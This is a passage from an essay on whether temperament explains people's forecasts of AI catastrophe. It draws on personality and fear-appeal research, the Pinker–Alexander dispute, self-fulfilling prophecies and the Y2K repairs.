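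Lerner and three colleagues tested this outside the laboratory about two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They had 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, think about aspects of the attacks likely to make them either frightened or angry. The frightened group gave higher chances of future terrorism than the angry group, both for themselves and for the country. This study is closer to the case of AI than Weinstein's because it includes a risk that people share. It also shows why calling someone gloomy explains so little. Someone angry at AI companies and someone afraid of their products might sign the same petition but give quite different forecasts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

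Passing emotions also don't easily explain forecasts that hardly change in eight weeks. The legal scholar Dan Kahan studied something more durable, people's views about how society should work. In 2009 he and his colleagues reported a survey of about 1,850 Americans on nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Among those who read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, 86% of people who favoured free enterprise and traditional authority thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 23% of those who favoured equality and collective action. People who had not read the account were much less divided.

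In a 2012 survey of 1,540 Americans, Kahan's team found that the people best at science and arithmetic were the most divided over the dangers of climate change. Kahan's explanation was that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so people who reason well use that skill to stay in agreement with their own side.

The result also has a less cynical explanation, which is that two people who trust different experts can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same text. Kahan's theory does fit one finding about AI, that the 2023 forecasters expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. But this would be an effect of loyalty rather than temperament. A naturally cheerful person who joined a group of worried researchers might end up with a high P(doom) simply by agreeing with them.

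### Personality, AI and the end of the world

A few psychologists have studied personality and AI directly. In *Attitudes towards AI* (2024), Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues wrote a twelve-item questionnaire measuring how favourably people think and feel about AI and intend to behave towards it. They gave it, along with standard personality tests, to Americans recruited online, and had 298 people left after removing careless respondents.

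The tests covered the "Big Five" personality traits, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (being warm and trusting) and neuroticism (being anxious and easily upset). They also covered narcissism, psychopathy, manipulativeness and the tendency to believe in conspiracies. Agreeable people liked AI more, while older people and those inclined to believe in conspiracies liked it less.

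Neuroticism made no clear difference to people's attitudes to AI, although Stein and colleagues had predicted that neurotic people would dislike it. This is the most interesting result here, because neuroticism is the trait one would expect to cause exaggerated fears. Together, age, sex and all the personality measures explained 14% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest came from other sources, including measurement error.

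Results vary between countries. *Relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits* surveyed 253 students in China and found a moderate correlation of 0.37 between openness and positive attitudes toward AI. In the American sample, openness had almost no association with attitudes after controlling for the other traits. More conscientious students in China were slightly less positive about AI, but conscientiousness was unrelated to attitudes in the United States.

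These questionnaires also measure whether people like AI, which is different from whether they expect it to kill them. Evan Hubinger, whose job is helping to build AI, could presumably score high on favourable attitudes despite his alarming forecast. A more relevant survey, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, measured how far people saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. Extraverted women were less inclined to see it that way, but the links with personality varied between men and women and between the two samples, so it would be rash to base a theory on them.

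James meant something close to a person's feeling about what sort of place the world is, which is broader than a trait like extraversion. Psychologists now measure such "world beliefs", including the belief that the world is dangerous. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* reviews evidence that these beliefs are fairly stable and depend little on experience. Living in an area with more crime, or going through traumatic events as an adult, does little to make people think the world is dangerous. Even Holocaust survivors differed only moderately in these beliefs from similar people who had not lived through the Holocaust.

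This is some of the best evidence for James's view. If people's sense of danger depends so little on the dangers they have met, they probably bring it to new subjects such as AI. However, a forecaster who feels that the world is dangerous can still do the calculations properly, and the research on world beliefs does not show how often that happens.

The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues came closer to the subject of catastrophe in *End of world beliefs are common*. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 American adults, among them Catholics, two kinds of Protestant, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third believed that the world would end in their lifetime. (The researchers had recruited for religious variety, so the share in the whole country may differ.)

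Billet's team asked about five aspects of people's beliefs about the end of the world, because they thought it too simple to ask only whether people expected it. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* lists these as how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a god or other supernatural force will, how much control one has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI, rated how severe it was, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it. Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) reports that these measures included martial law and spending a huge share of the national budget.

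People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, considered the risks more severe. People who expected a god to bring it about were less willing to support extreme measures. The patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking. People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme measures against it, which puzzled the researchers.

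The survey is evidence against the simple theory that some people are gloomy and the rest are not. Two people who both expect the world to end soon can disagree about whether to do anything, depending on who they think is in charge. But the survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether belief in the apocalypse makes people fear AI or fear of AI makes the apocalypse more believable. Its participants were also members of the public, most of whom have probably never tried to estimate the probability of extinction.

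### How little anyone has measured about forecasters

The most direct evidence about forecasters' temperament is a remark at the end of a study of another subject. In their report on the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues noted that the sceptics had spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered email more fully than the worried experts, and suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the worried experts might be more open to experience. The researchers did not test anyone's personality, and they offered both ideas as questions for later work.

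The sceptics may have met deadlines more reliably simply because forecasters are good at taking part in forecasting studies. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and a person usually has to answer a great many questions carefully and on time to become one. The worried participants were specialists with other work to do.

Eleven people on each side would also be far too few for a proper test. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in conscientiousness only if the average sceptic and the average worried expert differed by about 1.25 standard deviations, which would be remarkably large for a personality trait.

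A better study would be cheap to run. Psychologists have a standard ten-item questionnaire for optimism, with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", and it takes a couple of minutes. In an earlier forecasting tournament on world politics, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues tested 743 forecasters and found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness were associated with greater accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested a large group's temperament and compared the scores with their forecasts of catastrophe. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, published in 2026, is about extinction but again studies the general public.

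Suppose the 14% that Stein and colleagues found also applied to forecasts of AI catastrophe, so that personality explained 14% of their variation on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten counts equally. If everyone then had the same personality, the spread of forecasts would be about 93% of what it is now (the square root of 0.86). The roughly 170-fold gap between the worried experts' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% would shrink to about 115-fold. Personality would have to explain about 80% of the variation to bring the gap down to tenfold, which is far more than personality tests usually explain of the variation in people's opinions.

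The borrowed figure could easily be wrong for forecasters. Temperament may also work indirectly, by influencing which subjects people study, whose blogs they read and whom they befriend. Researchers who gave those people a questionnaire years later would attribute much of this indirect effect to the friends and the blogs. James would probably have considered it the important part. Still, anyone who attributes the whole gap to temperament is claiming a much larger effect than psychologists have found in the most comparable research.

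### The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

People have attributed one another's forecasts to character despite the lack of evidence. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued publicly in the autumn of 2026, partly about whether Pinker had been doing this.

On September 20, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and complained that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous". In a second post, he accused Pinker of making or promoting personal attacks, which he said included claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that nobody can trust them because they lead "unconventional lifestyles".

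Pinker replied six days later that he had never called Alexander names, apologised for any offence, and praised his brilliance and integrity. He stood by his view that most stories of AI doom were preposterous, but said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. He also declined the debate because, he wrote, such events reward clever insults and bring out people's wish to dominate. He compared himself to a duellist who fires into the ground.

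Alexander answered in October that he agreed about debates, but that he had proposed one because duels are illegal in California, not to find the truth. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage and watch him squirm. But he replied to Pinker's arguments one by one before complaining about his conduct, so a reader can assess the replies without taking a view on the complaints.

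*Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations on Pablo Stafforini's website, includes a passage from an earlier, calmer essay by Alexander about readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI. Alexander thought respect was irrelevant. He described Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments", and recommended that readers ignore the person and judge them for themselves.

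According to Robbins, who reviewed the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Pinker dismissed Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone as "moods with decimal points" in his November essay. The phrase is unkind but has some support. In surveys of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded, as one would expect if the answers reflected mood.

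The phrase fits the sceptics at least as well. Pinker reports Alexander's estimates as one in five and one in three, without decimal points, whereas the sceptics of 2023 gave a median of 0.12%. Calling a scenario preposterous also expresses a low probability, and leaving out the number does not make the judgement less of a mood. A better test would be whether a forecast changes for good reasons. Three of the worried experts in 2023 lowered theirs because policymakers had begun to pay attention to AI, which suggests that their forecasts were more than moods.

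Stein and colleagues cite earlier public surveys in which women were more concerned about AI than men, although they found no clear difference in their own sample. Those surveys are evidence against the claim that only men fear AI. Most people who write about AI doom may be men, but many of the people who build AI and expect it to go well are men too.

Robbins's fictional Rand concludes that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what the quarrel is about. That is a fair criticism of how such arguments look to outsiders. A calm manner is not evidence that the risk is low, since someone who believed that nothing could be done might also be calm.

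Few people are more pessimistic about AI than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so they have had to answer the charge that their pessimism is a matter of temperament. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they are far more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, new drugs and several other technologies. They say they are probably less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst outcomes of climate change. They also think well of human nature and expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

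If that is accurate, a general tendency to expect the worst cannot explain their view of AI. But their account relies on self-description. They add in a footnote that by disposition they are neither optimists nor pessimists but "realists", and nearly everyone believes that about themselves. Their account also does not rule out narrower biases. A person could love most technologies and still be too easily impressed by a certain style of argument, or too attached to a conclusion after defending it for twenty years.

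### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if someone proved that Alexander's forecast came from an anxious temperament, the forecast could still be right. Philosophers call judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing in front of a fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of information about molecules, but chemists accept the ring structure because experiments support it.

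The origin of a belief matters when people have no other grounds for it. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that such a pill was the only reason for your belief, you should stop relying on the belief until you had looked the matter up, because the pill would have convinced you whatever had happened. But learning about the pill would not show that Napoleon won.

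A debunking argument of this kind therefore has to show that the belief comes from something that would have produced it whether or not it was true, and that the believer has no good independent reason for it. Even then, the argument shows only that the belief is unsupported.

How much an expert's alarm should raise your estimate of a danger depends on how easily that expert is alarmed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you give a danger a 5% chance of being real, and then a researcher raises the alarm. If the researcher would do so in 90% of cases where the danger was real and 10% of cases where it was not, your estimate should rise to about 32%. If the researcher is so anxious that they would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where the danger was real and 80% of cases where it was not, your estimate should rise only to about 5.6%. The anxious researcher may still be right, but their alarm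 is very weak evidence.

Temperament matters more when a forecast is a bare number than when it comes with an argument. When Hubinger gives a figure of more than 10% without showing how he reached it, readers have to rely on his judgement, and it is reasonable to ask what might distort it. When Yudkowsky and Soares publish their reasons, readers can examine those reasons. Temperament still has some effect, since a gloomy person will search harder for arguments that support gloomy conclusions and may leave out the best replies. Readers can deal with that by reading the critics as well.

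By the same reasoning, a judgement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's inclinations. An alarm is stronger evidence from someone who usually likes new technology than from someone who usually opposes it, and reassurance is stronger evidence from a natural worrier. If Yudkowsky and Soares have described themselves accurately, their warning deserves slightly more weight for this reason.

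People also dismiss forecasts of catastrophe by attributing them to financial motives. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Alexander replies that leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. This is a good reply, because a motive cannot cause a belief that came before it. But the same timing might suggest that these people were disposed to fear AI, since they feared it before anyone had built a system worth fearing. Alexander could answer that they had arguments at the time, but that answer depends on whether the arguments were good.

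One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that worried experts had more reason to deceive themselves than superforecasters did. The reader argued that people working on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, and that stories of damnation and salvation have always given people meaning. A superforecaster who raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little. The point about incentives is reasonable, but it leaves out that the worried experts could die if they are right, which presumably gives them a reason to hope they are wrong.

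Another common suspicion is that some people enjoy the thought of the end of the world. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), on Oxford's Uehiro blog, concludes that this could not explain the warnings of climate scientists. Some members of the public may enjoy predictions of collapse, but the scientists collect evidence under hostile scrutiny, worry about the future and sometimes decide not to have children. The post concedes that doomsday cults have had sincere believers too. The scientists' sincerity shows that they are not pretending, but the scrutiny of their work is much better evidence that they are right.

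*Varieties of doom* argues that "doom" covers many different outcomes, and that when people who fear AI stop believing in one of them, they transfer their anxiety to the next, which is why discussion so rarely changes their minds. This may well happen, but somebody who never felt anxious could behave in nearly the same way. Suppose a forecaster sees three independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, for a total risk of about 27%. An argument that ruled out one route would lower the total only to 19%. If the forecaster suddenly judged the other two routes more likely, so that the total stayed at 27%, that would suggest anxiety.

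Each of these arguments has a counterpart about optimists. Optimists may prefer not to worry, may own shares in technology companies, or may have written successful books about how much life has improved. People who have lived only through quiet decades may find catastrophe hard to imagine. Dismissing Pinker's case against AI doom on these grounds would be as unfair as dismissing Alexander's forecast because he worries.

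Marcus shows that one can reject a fear of catastrophe and still treat the person voicing it fairly. He considers extinction by 2030 an absurd fear, but when people attacked Jacob Coxon, who had just made it famous, Marcus objected that they were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He then separated the claims Coxon was in a position to know about, such as what staff at the two companies believed, from those outside his expertise. Coxon's career matters for the first kind of claim, because readers have to take his word for it.

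A reader who distrusted both sides equally would still not get a low estimate. The average of the worried experts' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 10%, roughly the figure that Hubinger's critics called ridiculous. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.7%. Forecasters have respectable arguments for each method, and someone who wanted a particular answer could choose the method that gave it.

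## Whether hope or fear changes the outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast that AI will kill everyone can affect the outcome. It may lead people to regulate AI, give up on regulating it, or hurry to build it before somebody worse does. Optimists therefore accuse pessimists of making things worse by frightening the public, and pessimists accuse optimists of making things worse by reassuring it.

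### A world "not certain to be saved"

In *Pragmatism and Religion*, the last lecture of *Pragmatism*, William James defined pessimism as the doctrine that the world's salvation is impossible and optimism as the doctrine that it is inevitable. He placed "meliorism" between them, which treats salvation as a possibility that becomes more probable as more of the conditions for it are met. James let his audience interpret "salvation" however they liked.

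He distinguished two senses of "possible". In the weak sense, a chicken is possible if nothing rules it out. In the stronger sense, an egg must already exist, preferably with a hen incubating it. By the stronger standard, a good outcome from AI is a well-grounded possibility only to the extent that some of what it requires already exists, such as reliable ways to test a model or laws that officials enforce.

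By James's definitions, nearly everyone in the debate about AI is a meliorist. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think humanity can stop building AI. Steven Pinker does not think safety is inevitable, and says in his essay from *Enlightenment Now* that ending the dangers of climate change and nuclear war will take "enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure, and will". People in the debate disagree about how much effort AI requires and whether people will make that effort.

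James imagined the world's creator offering people a place in a world that would be safe only if everyone did their "level best". To accept, they would have to trust one another enough to face the risk. He thought most people would accept and only "morbid minds" would refuse. Critics of AI companies could reply that nobody made this offer to most of the people who would bear the risk from AI.

In an essay collected in *The Will to Believe* (1897), William James described a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap and has never made one like it. He will probably land safely if he feels confident, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James concluded that when a belief helps make itself true, a person can reasonably adopt it before the evidence is in.

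The climber, though, is confident only that he will land *if he jumps*. If he had believed he was perfectly safe on the ledge, he would have stayed there until he froze. His confidence is also useful only because he has no other way down, whereas people who want to pause AI think humanity can still turn back. Hope may steady a climber's legs or make legislators more willing to negotiate a treaty, but it can't make a faulty alignment method work.

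### Forecasts that change what they predict

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton told a parable about a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to collapse and all try to withdraw their money. He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, Merton mainly used the idea to explain racial discrimination.

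Merton called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", one that fails because people respond to it. In an earlier essay, from 1936, he gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly because of it, and their unions helped prevent it from coming true.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such reactions could matter. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if people make no strong effort to prevent it, and a 2% chance if they do. Someone who is 90% sure that people will make the effort should put the overall chance at 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). Now suppose the public becomes so confident of a good outcome that the chance of a strong effort falls to 50%. The overall chance of catastrophe rises to 11%, even though the risks with and without the effort are still 2%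 and 20%.

Two people could also hold those two estimates at the same time while disagreeing only about whether others will act. No experiment on the technology would bring their estimates closer. The person who says 3.8% is in an odd position, because that low figure depends on many other people being worried enough to act.

Forecasting is harder when the forecaster knows that readers will react. Suppose the chance of a strong effort is 50% if the published risk is zero, and rises by four percentage points for every point of published risk. With a forecast of zero, the true risk is 11%. With a forecast of 11%, the chance of a strong effort rises to 94% and the true risk falls to about 3%. Readers' reactions make both forecasts wrong. Only a forecast of about 6.4% would still be right after publication. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast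 exists under fairly general conditions, so readers' reactions do not make accurate public forecasts impossible. But finding it requires knowing how people will react.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about whether effort helps, because societies tend to make strong efforts when a danger looks serious. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be serious or mild. If it is serious, a strong effort is 80% likely and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%. If it is mild, a strong effort is only 20% likely and cuts the risk from 1% to zero. Catastrophe then follows in 8% of the cases where people make a strong effort and 6.8% of the cases where they don't. The effort appears to do harm, though it reduces the risk whether the danger is serious or mild. Researchers who want to know whether prevention works should therefore ask forecasters how much an effort would change the risk,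 rather than how high the risk would be if one happened.

### The year-2000 computer problem

The year-2000 problem seems an ideal test of whether a warning can prevent a disaster. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s shortened years to two digits because computer memory was expensive, and they expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000.

In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The committee's March 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, called the problem a "worldwide collective crisis", but by then the committee expected only a bump in the road for the United States. According to Internet Scout's summary, the committee thought the worst effects would come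 abroad and was particularly concerned about Russia's nuclear power stations and missiles.

Nobody is sure how much the Y2K repairs cost. Pinker puts the worldwide figure at $100 billion. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin put it at hundreds of billions and considered most of the spending unproductive or misdirected. In *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), he wrote that Australia's government alone was willing to spend $12 billion.

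Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, though some of the failures were serious for the people involved. In Sheffield, a computer miscalculated mothers' ages, so a hospital told 154 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). Supporters of the repairs argued that the lack of disruption showed the money had been well spent, according to *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* in The Canberra Times. The lack of disruption doesn't prove this by itself, because there would also have been none if the danger had never existed. Pinker compares the programmers to a man who sells elephant repellent and points to the absence of elephants.

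The countries that prepared least provide a better test, and the committee had made a prediction about them. If preparation prevented disaster, they should have suffered badly. Quiggin, like Pinker, regards their lack of trouble as clear evidence that the risks were overstated. Bennett replied that there had been more problems overseas than the press reported, and that many people were too embarrassed to mention theirs (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). People might have hidden payroll errors out of embarrassment, but they could not have hidden a national power cut.

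This evidence counts strongly against the predictions of general collapse, but less strongly against the repairs themselves. The countries that did little mostly depended less on old computers and could install software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Their experience does not show what would have happened to a large American bank that left thirty-year-old programs alone, and the organisations with the most to fear generally prepared the most. The repairs to big, old systems probably prevented real failures, while much of the other checking prevented nothing. A short official review in the United States reached a similar judgement. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin says the review declared the programme a success but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever failed.

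Some people thought the repairs were worthwhile even without a disaster to prevent. In the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* that January, Rankin (2000) argued that the benefits had exceeded the costs. Australia's Treasury had suggested beforehand that new equipment bought because of the scare could raise productivity. It also thought the greatest immediate threat might be a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers. As with Merton's bank, the damage would then have come from people's fear rather than from computer failures.

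Quiggin reports that almost no serious peer-reviewed research compared the costs and benefits of the possible responses. Governments spent heavily anyway. He contrasts this with climate change, where decades of research have failed to move governments to vigorous action. The amount of evidence about a danger evidently does not determine how hard people try to prevent it.

The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby describes a manager in the repair effort who ran a large British project and expected the effects to be small. When his superiors became very worried, he did not tell them he thought this, because he needed their support to get the changes made. His silence may have been good for the project, but anyone who judged the danger by the level of alarm in his company would have been misled.

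Even if preparation alone prevented serious Y2K failures, it had unusual advantages, none of which applies to the dangers people fear from AI. Everyone knew the deadline years ahead, as the Australian Treasury pointed out. Engineers understood the fault and could test for it by setting a clock forward, and no company stood to profit by leaving it in place.

### Experiments with frightening messages

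Psychologists have tested many times whether fear moves people to act. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covers 127 papers and more than 27,000 people. Most of the studies compared people who received a frightening message, often about their health, with people who received a milder message or none. The frightening messages had a modest effect, changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The average person in the frightened group would therefore score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

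Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they also told people they could do something and that it would help (0.43 standard deviations, against 0.21 without this). They also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than for a lasting change of habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances in which fear backfired and found none.

These results are evidence against the idea that frightening people generally makes them give up. But a person who stops smoking protects their own lungs, whereas hardly anyone acting alone can noticeably reduce the danger from AI. Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person's actions also make almost no difference to the harm that person faces.

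In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large team published a study that tested eleven approaches to climate messaging on more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. One approach was a gloomy message about the consequences of warming, designed to cause negative emotions. It increased sharing of climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. The researchers also gave participants the tedious task of screening pages of numbers, and had a tree planted for each page completed. None of the eleven approaches, including the gloomy message, increased the number of trees, and some reduced it.

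The tree task measures whether people will put up with boredom for a cause a few minutes after reading about it. Societies control technologies through laws and agreements, and rarely through millions of people each doing a small chore. These laws and agreements often begin when a few people with some influence hear about the problem. If gloom makes people pass on a warning, it may help even though the average reader does nothing else.

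### Whether talk of doom backfires

Pinker says in the subtitle of his open letter to Scott Alexander that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Marcus goes further, saying that the constant focus on the end of the world has already made the situation worse.

In the earlier essay, Pinker worried most about fatalism, since people who think humanity is finished have no reason to make sacrifices for it. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

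The same survey also supports the other side. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley reported that almost 80% of all their respondents agreed that people needed to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. Many people must have agreed with both this statement and the one about protecting their families. The two views are compatible, so the survey is poor evidence that alarm makes people passive.

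Pinker's second reason was that people can only worry about so much, so exotic dangers take attention away from real ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The result weakens Marcus's complaint as well as Pinker's, although it comes from survey answers, and the two kinds of risk may still compete for politicians' time.

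The third reason was that people who fear a disaster can cause one. Pinker's examples are the American fear of a "missile gap", which he says set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq to remove weapons that did not exist. This is his strongest argument because it does not depend on fear making people give up; frightened people may act decisively and make things worse.

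Fear of AI may have sped up its development. People who feared what AI might do founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, hoping to develop it more safely than others would, and both companies are now among the leaders of the race that pessimists want to stop. Somebody else might have started that race without them. But if fear did speed it up, the warnings of the 2010s were partly self-fulfilling, and the people who gave them have more reason than Pinker to be troubled by that.

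A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter on existential threats, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that how a warning makes people feel has no bearing on whether it is true. Pinker says much the same. If the danger is real, an expert who stays quiet to keep people hopeful takes away their chance to act on it.

The main reply to Pinker is that alarm came before most of the successes that optimists celebrate. Chemists warned about the ozone layer, biologists about gene splicing, and parents about fallout from nuclear tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems that alarm leads to success, because almost nobody tries to control a danger that no one has mentioned. Alarm is nearly always necessary for control, but it isn't enough. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and sales resumed the next year.

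The successful alarms did resemble Tannenbaum's more effective messages in giving people something to do. Customers could stop buying certain spray cans, and Paul Berg, in his letter, asked colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. A statement that humanity is probably doomed gives people nothing to do. Still, the opponents of leaded petrol also had a clear request, and they lost to companies that were making money from the fuel.

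People who fear AI disagree about what to ask for. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (November 2026), Mowshowitz describes a strategy called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), in which people at AI companies quit and tell everyone else to stop as well. Alexander supports a global pause but worries that too many people are insisting too loudly on this strategy. Mowshowitz thinks people who leave leading companies while raising the alarm obviously have an effect, though he adds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it seems. Jacob Coxon's resignation got attention, and less than three months later Anthropic delayed training its next model, but the timing does not show that the resignation led to the delay.

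Forecasters have a motive to publish a high number if they believe that fear produces effort, or a low one if they believe that it produces despair. Readers who suspect either motive will discount both kinds of forecast. A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by publishing separate conditional forecasts, such as a 20% chance of catastrophe without a strong effort and 2% with one. Readers' reactions don't make these figures wrong, because each figure already assumes a level of effort. Readers can also compare the two to see how much their own effort might reduce the risk, which they can't do with a single figure of 3.8% or 11%.
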